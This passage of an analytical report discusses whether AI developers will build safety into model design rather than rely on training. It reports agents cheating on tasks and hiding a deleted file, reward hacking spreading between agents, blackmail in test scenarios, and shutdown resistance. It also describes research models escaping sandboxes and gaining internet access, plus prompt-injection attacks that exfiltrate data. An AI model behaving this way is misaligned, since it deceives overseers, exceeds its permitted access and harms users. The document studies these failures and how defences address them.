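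Bengio and colleagues answer several other objections themselves.

| Objection | Their reply | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A system built for accuracy might change the world to make it more predictable | The data is fixed before training, so changing the world doesn't improve the score | Data from after deployment can still go into the training of a later model |
| The Predictor may learn what people say and not what is true, since most of its data consists of people's claims | Training makes it estimate whether each claim is true as part of explaining why someone made it | They say this assumption needs testing |
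| Its answers may not match what it believes | It has to state its intermediate reasoning in words and calculate its answer from that | Beliefs that can't be put into words could stay hidden |

The paper also gives only requirements for the software that rewrites the training data, not a finished method. It does not cover prompt injection, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) fairly describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

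Experiments matter more now than further proofs, and LawZero has the money to run them. In July 2026, it received computing resources from NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale (LawZero, 2026). In September, it announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). Its list of publications does not appear to include results from a trained Predictor yet.

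Ordinary software could enforce part of the design by keeping all feedback from deployment out of the training run. Honesty would still have to come from training, though there would be better reasons than usual to expect it.

### How much training achieves

Cheating rates in current models show how much a developer's choices matter. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the worst result, 62.8%, came from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file another team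 was using and didn't report it.

No known difference in architecture would explain a nearly eightyfold range, so training is the most likely cause. Differences in ability probably contribute, since a model that can do a task properly has less need to cheat. But the UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating among very able models. It tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, and counted any attempt to break the rules or leave the scope of the task as cheating. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, reports rates from 7.8% to 14.1%, and says the institute thinks cheating depends largely on training methods and not only on ability. The true rates may be higher, because the institute's monitor can miss cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when testers asked the models about the cheating afterwards, the models said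 it was wrong less than half the time.

A low rate of cheating in a single agent may also not carry over to a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Software that controls what agents can read could remove a cheat from the shared record instead of just marking it as rejected, but something would have to recognise the cheat first.

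### Starting earlier

Developers usually add safety training near the end of a model's training, and later fine-tuning can weaken it. Two studies from 2026 tried adding it during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had small models write out what a request was for, what might follow from answering it and how best to respond. They then trained each model on its own filtered examples, which covered both harmful requests and ordinary problems.

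| Model | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after | Usefulness score before | Usefulness score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 30.4% | 8.4% | 29.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.1% | 6.6% | 47.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 25.4% | 4.9% | 70.3 | 77.1 |

The gain in usefulness is less impressive than it looks, because the original models had not yet learned to follow instructions. More importantly, the models kept most of their safety after later training that contained no safety examples. The study used fixed collections of attacks, so it doesn't show how the models would fare against an attacker who adapts.

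Desiree Cho and her co-authors trained models on material based on Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety* reports that these models were less likely to blackmail people in test scenarios, and that several improvements lasted through further training. Some improvements faded in the situations where people would most want them, when the models were under pressure or faced conflicting values.

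### What testing can't establish

Defences that look sound at first can fail under sustained attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put secrets in a model's instructions and had an automated attacker, which learned from each round, try to extract them. None of the added defences failed completely in the first 250 attempts, but every defence that relied on a model eventually did, the strongest after more than 2,700 attempts. A check in ordinary code, which blocked any reply containing text from the instructions, let nothing through in 15,000 attempts.

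The count of zero leaks is partly a result of how the researchers defined a leak. They counted one only if the reply contained the secret or other text from the instructions, which is also what the check looked for, so both would have missed a disguised secret. Most of the researchers work for a company that sells tools for validating such safeguards. The failures are more informative than the success, although most of the failed defences were extra instructions rather than extra training. The check worked because a password is a known string of characters. It could not have stopped the model from paraphrasing a confidential plan.

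Testing also provides little evidence about very rare failures. If a model passes all of n independent tests, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show at that confidence level that the rate is below one in a million, the tester needs about three million passed tests, with no failures, and the result applies only to situations like those tested.

It may be impossible to test AI systems in the situations that matter most. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, considers this the fundamental problem, because a system must turn down a real chance to do catastrophic harm, but nobody can safely give it one to see what it does. A system with bad aims might also fake good behaviour in tests. Carlsmith proposes ruling out such faking first, then studying how behaviour in safe situations carries over to dangerous ones until developers can predict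 it with confidence. He doesn't present this as a solution, and he expects it to require a lot of new science.

Shutdown shows how little a guarantee can cover. Ordinary software can stop a model whatever the model outputs, provided the model can't interfere with the switch or run a copy of itself elsewhere. A model that accepts shutdown doesn't try to do either. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes resist being shut down before they finish a task. The table sorts accepting shutdown and five other properties by the strongest grade anyone has achieved so far.

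| Property | Strongest grade so far | What structure or outside software guarantees | What still depends on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool limits | Outside enforcement | An agent can't use a tool that the software withholds | Whether it uses its permitted tools well |
| Instruction-data separation | Structural aid | ASIDE gives data tokens different embeddings | Whether the model ignores commands in the data |
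| Absent knowledge | Structural aid | A module that GRAM's operator deletes contributes nothing | How much the rest of the model knows |
| Readable reasoning | Structural aid | A standard transformer must pass long calculations through text | Whether the text gives its real reasons |
| Honesty | Trained property | Only the form of an answer | Whether the answer matches what the model believes |
| Accepting shutdown | Trained property | Software can stop a model that can't reach the switch | Whether the model tries to prevent it |

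## Would AI developers adopt built-in safety?

AI developers already build some safety into the software around their models. They have been much slower to change the models themselves, and earlier security transitions suggest this will continue. Limits on an agent's tools resemble OpenSSH's privilege separation, which its developers could ship as an update. A new model architecture is riskier, because a company has to commit to it before an expensive training run and may not be able to tell afterwards how much it improved safety.

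### The cost of a wrong choice

The risk of trying a safety design depends largely on how late a developer can still back out.

| What has to change | Examples | If the design disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| Only the software around the model | Sandboxes, tool limits, information-flow control | The developer edits it or switches it off |
| A finished model, by further training | ASIDE's rotated embeddings, attention gates, REX | The developer goes back to the saved weights |
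| The pretraining run | GRAM's modules, sparse weights, Steerling's concept layer | The developer repeats the run or releases a worse model |

If a pretraining run costs $500 million and an untried architecture has a 5% chance of spoiling it, the expected loss is $25 million, not counting months of delay. A $1 million fine-tuning experiment loses far less even if it fails completely. Trials on small models reduce the risk of an untried architecture but don't remove it. GRAM's largest test model, for example, was far smaller than the leading models.

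Standard transformers already limit hidden reasoning, so developers can keep that limit without changing anything, but they have a reason to give it up if looped models need much less computing power.

### No old code to convert

Google made Android safer by writing new components in Rust while keeping the old C++ code running. Starting seems even easier for AI developers, because they usually train each generation of models from scratch and don't have to convert the old ones. But they would have to adopt a new architecture for a whole model at once, whereas an Android engineer can try Rust in one component first.

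Like old code, developers' training software, chips and years of practice at tuning standard transformers also make it harder to switch to a new architecture. GRAM's modules work with all three, but sparse weights don't.

A company that trains its own model can adopt built-in safety on its own, as Apple did with memory tagging, so AI developers mostly avoid the deadlock that held up CHERI. Only a handful of companies train the leading models, so a few decisions to adopt it could protect most users.

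Competition makes each of those decisions harder. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it if a new design delayed its work by six weeks.

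Amodei (2026) thinks competition can also help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company's influence, and the approach works only for practices that outsiders know about, so a company that keeps its architecture secret from competitors can't use it to impress recruits. CISA's pledge also offered companies a better reputation, and there is little evidence that it changed their designs.

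### Who can see the benefit, and who gets it

Android's managers could count memory bugs and see the count fall, but AI developers rarely have a comparable measure of safety. For example, Anthropic measured a much higher attack success rate for Claude Opus 5 when using a stronger attacker.

Information-flow control is the AI design with the best evidence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven real attacks on agents and finds that information went where it shouldn't have in every one. The researchers chose the attacks themselves, but a company can replay them to test whether its software blocks them. There is no comparable way for a company that removes virology from a model to measure how many pandemics it prevented.

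Different safety properties also benefit different people. Stopping models from escaping a test protects the lab's own computers. Making an agent resist prompt injection mostly benefits customers, who may pay for it. Removing dangerous knowledge mainly benefits the public, while some customers get a model with less medical knowledge. On this factor alone, containment should spread first and removable knowledge last.

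### What developers have paid for so far

Anthropic's latest delay gives some idea of what a developer will sacrifice for safety. In November 2026 the company postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work.

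The delay gave Anthropic time to protect its weights better and to improve alignment. It doesn't show that the company would accept a six-week delay for a new architecture. Adopting a new architecture is also riskier than waiting to start a run, because a bad architecture could waste all of the training. Still, investors apparently didn't punish the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news.

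Other pauses in 2026 came after something had gone wrong, much as the launch of Site Isolation came after Spectre. Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI paused reward-based training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned reward-based training run was still on hold in August.

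OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models in training and testing. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as running the monitored models, or about $20 million for every $100 million spent running them. GRAM lost only a few percent of its general performance. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that overhead alone can't explain why developers would choose monitoring over removable modules. A more likely reason is that a company can cut back its monitoring as soon as it finds something better, but has to keep an architecture until the next model.

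### Containment inside OpenAI

OpenAI's main structural response to the Hugging Face incident was to isolate its models. It stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let the work resume piece by piece under stricter controls. By November it was training models without live internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A control system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. The output also stops if the control system becomes unavailable, the kind of fail-safe default Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

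The barriers have not held perfectly. In September, monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The company also had its strongest models attack the barriers. The results included escapes from hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to isolate a program, and new paths to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. OpenAI's barriers have to resist the improving models inside them, whereas OpenSSH's monitor only had to resist human attackers.

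### What Google and Microsoft have shipped

Google's Chrome browser has an agent that can click and type on websites for the user. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google extended Site Isolation to this agent. For each task, the design keeps one list of websites the agent may read and another of those where it may also act. If an advertisement on a shopping page comes from a site on neither list, Chrome doesn't show it to the model.

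Ordinary software enforces parts of this design. The agent has no direct access to stored passwords, and it must ask the user before opening any site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks. Chrome also lets the model write only known public web addresses, because an address can carry secrets. In an earlier attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, a malicious document planted an instruction in the app's memory, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker inside the address of an invisible image.

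Other parts depend on trained models. One of them, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action, not the raw web page, so text on a malicious page can't reach it directly. Similar checks determine which websites belong on the lists. If they wrongly approve a site, the browser will enforce a list that includes it. Google's first version also simplified the design by using a single list of sites where the agent could both read and act. Google Cloud describes the same protections for business users of Chrome's automatic browsing.

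A model has to draw up the lists because nobody can write them in advance. An Android developer can choose an app's permissions once, since the app does a fixed set of jobs. An agent's user can give it a new job at any time, in ordinary language, and the right permissions change with each job. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats translating such requests into exact rules as an open research problem. The comparison with OpenSSH fails here too, because a login follows the same few steps every time and OpenSSH's programmers could write down what to allow at each one.

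Microsoft has gone furthest with information-flow control. Its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports. One report contains hidden instructions to post a file of passwords as a public reply. The model may obey and open the file, but the software then labels everything in the conversation private and blocks the public reply. With some settings, the software instead lets a person decide whether to post the reply, and a careless person could approve it.

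Developers have to switch on this experimental protection and label each source of data. The software treats any unlabeled tool as trusted and public, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default, and Microsoft is asking developers whether to reverse that default. Microsoft also advises against using the labels for agents whose worst failure is a wrong answer, and for prototypes that the extra work would slow down.

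Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a similar feature in GitHub's command-line coding agent. It is also off unless the user sets a flag, and it covers only some of GitHub's own tools. Labels work best if the makers of other tools supply them, which could have produced a deadlock like CHERI's. Microsoft mostly avoids this by putting the labels in an optional field of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Older software can ignore the field. For tools without labels, Microsoft offers a gateway that adds them, but someone has to define the format of each tool's results, write a function to pass the labels on, and write or choose a rule for when the tool may run.

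Hardly any software used Intel's MPX, which shows what can happen to optional protection that takes work to set up. Microsoft's version slows programs less than MPX did, but it probably won't protect many people until it is on by default.

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which are coding tools, can also run commands in a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses those commands can reach. The leading companies rely on training to get models to tell instructions from data. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to rank a developer's instructions above a user's, and a user's above anything in a web page. No leading developer appears to have said that any of its released models uses rotated embeddings, attention gates or removable knowledge modules. One could be using such a design without saying so, since these companies publish little about their architectures.

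### What would spread next

If the historical pattern holds, developers would next adopt changes they can make to a finished model. Attention gates are a good candidate because they don't change the original weights, and a company can compare the model with and without them in an afternoon. But with the gates, Llama 3.3 70B completed far fewer tasks on one agent benchmark, and that kind of loss stops product managers from approving a security feature. A version that avoided it could spread quickly.

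Developers would adopt designs that need a new pretraining run last, and of these they would adopt GRAM first. Anthropic already offers one underlying model as both Fable and Mythos, with weaker safeguards for vetted organisations. A company that sells access this way could use GRAM's removable modules to separate the two versions more firmly, so it would get some of the benefit itself. Sparse models cost far more and have no such customers to cover the expense.

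An alarming enough event could change this order. Google could respond to Spectre quickly because Site Isolation was nearly ready. Testing GRAM on larger models now would let AI developers respond quickly too.

### Models anyone can download

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A hospital that does so to summarise its email can surround the model with permission limits and information-flow labels, which work as well as they would around any other model. The hospital has no reason to remove these protections because it wants them.

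Someone who downloads the model to make a weapon can run it without that software. They can also delete an attention gate or a causal mask, or fine-tune away a refusal. The most a developer can do is leave the dangerous knowledge out, which slows but doesn't stop an attacker who has suitable texts to train the model on.

GRAM is attractive to these developers because a company could publish the core of a model, keep the virology module on its own computers for approved researchers, and pay for one training run instead of two. The company also can't fix or withdraw a model after people have copied it, so it has more reason than rivals that don't publish their models to get the design right before release.

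Open release makes some safety claims easier to check. Anyone can confirm that a downloaded model has a causal mask, or calculate how long a chain of reasoning it can carry out without showing it. Checking that a developer deleted a module before release is harder. The deleted module leaves no trace in the weights, so outsiders have to test the model for the knowledge that was supposed to be removed.

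### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring safety by construction. For uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, companies must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and use other controls for the remaining risks. People must also be able to interrupt such a system, for example with a stop button.

The duty is weaker than it sounds, because "technically feasible" leaves room for argument about designs that nobody has tried at scale, and because some risks have no structural fix. For example, a company can ensure that the recruiter's CV-scoring model has no power to send email or change records. But no permission limit will prevent a hidden line in a CV from raising the score, because the model must be allowed to produce a score.

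Rules for the developers of the most powerful models specify less about design. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for risk assessments and suitable safeguards, but largely lets companies choose the safeguards. OpenAI has published a framework explaining how its practices align with both. The framework builds on the company's existing system for managing risk, so compliance evidently didn't require a new kind of model. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers a company's procedures. No major AI law, standard or procurement rule appears to require a particular model architecture or information-flow control.

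Courts may also pressure developers to adopt safeguards. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments, and that the state wants a court order requiring safeguards. If the state wins, OpenAI would be legally required to contain its agents, and other developers would have reason to do the same.

The companies themselves are asking for more regulation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require companies that develop, run or deploy models to secure the systems they control. Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and rules that allow powerful models to be blocked if their safety hasn't kept up.

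Testing alone would give developers little reason to build safety in, because a well-trained model could pass as easily as a system that makes the failure impossible. Amodei's proposal also includes outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with employee-like access. They could read the code, confirm that a block applies to every action, and give the company credit for it without publishing the design.
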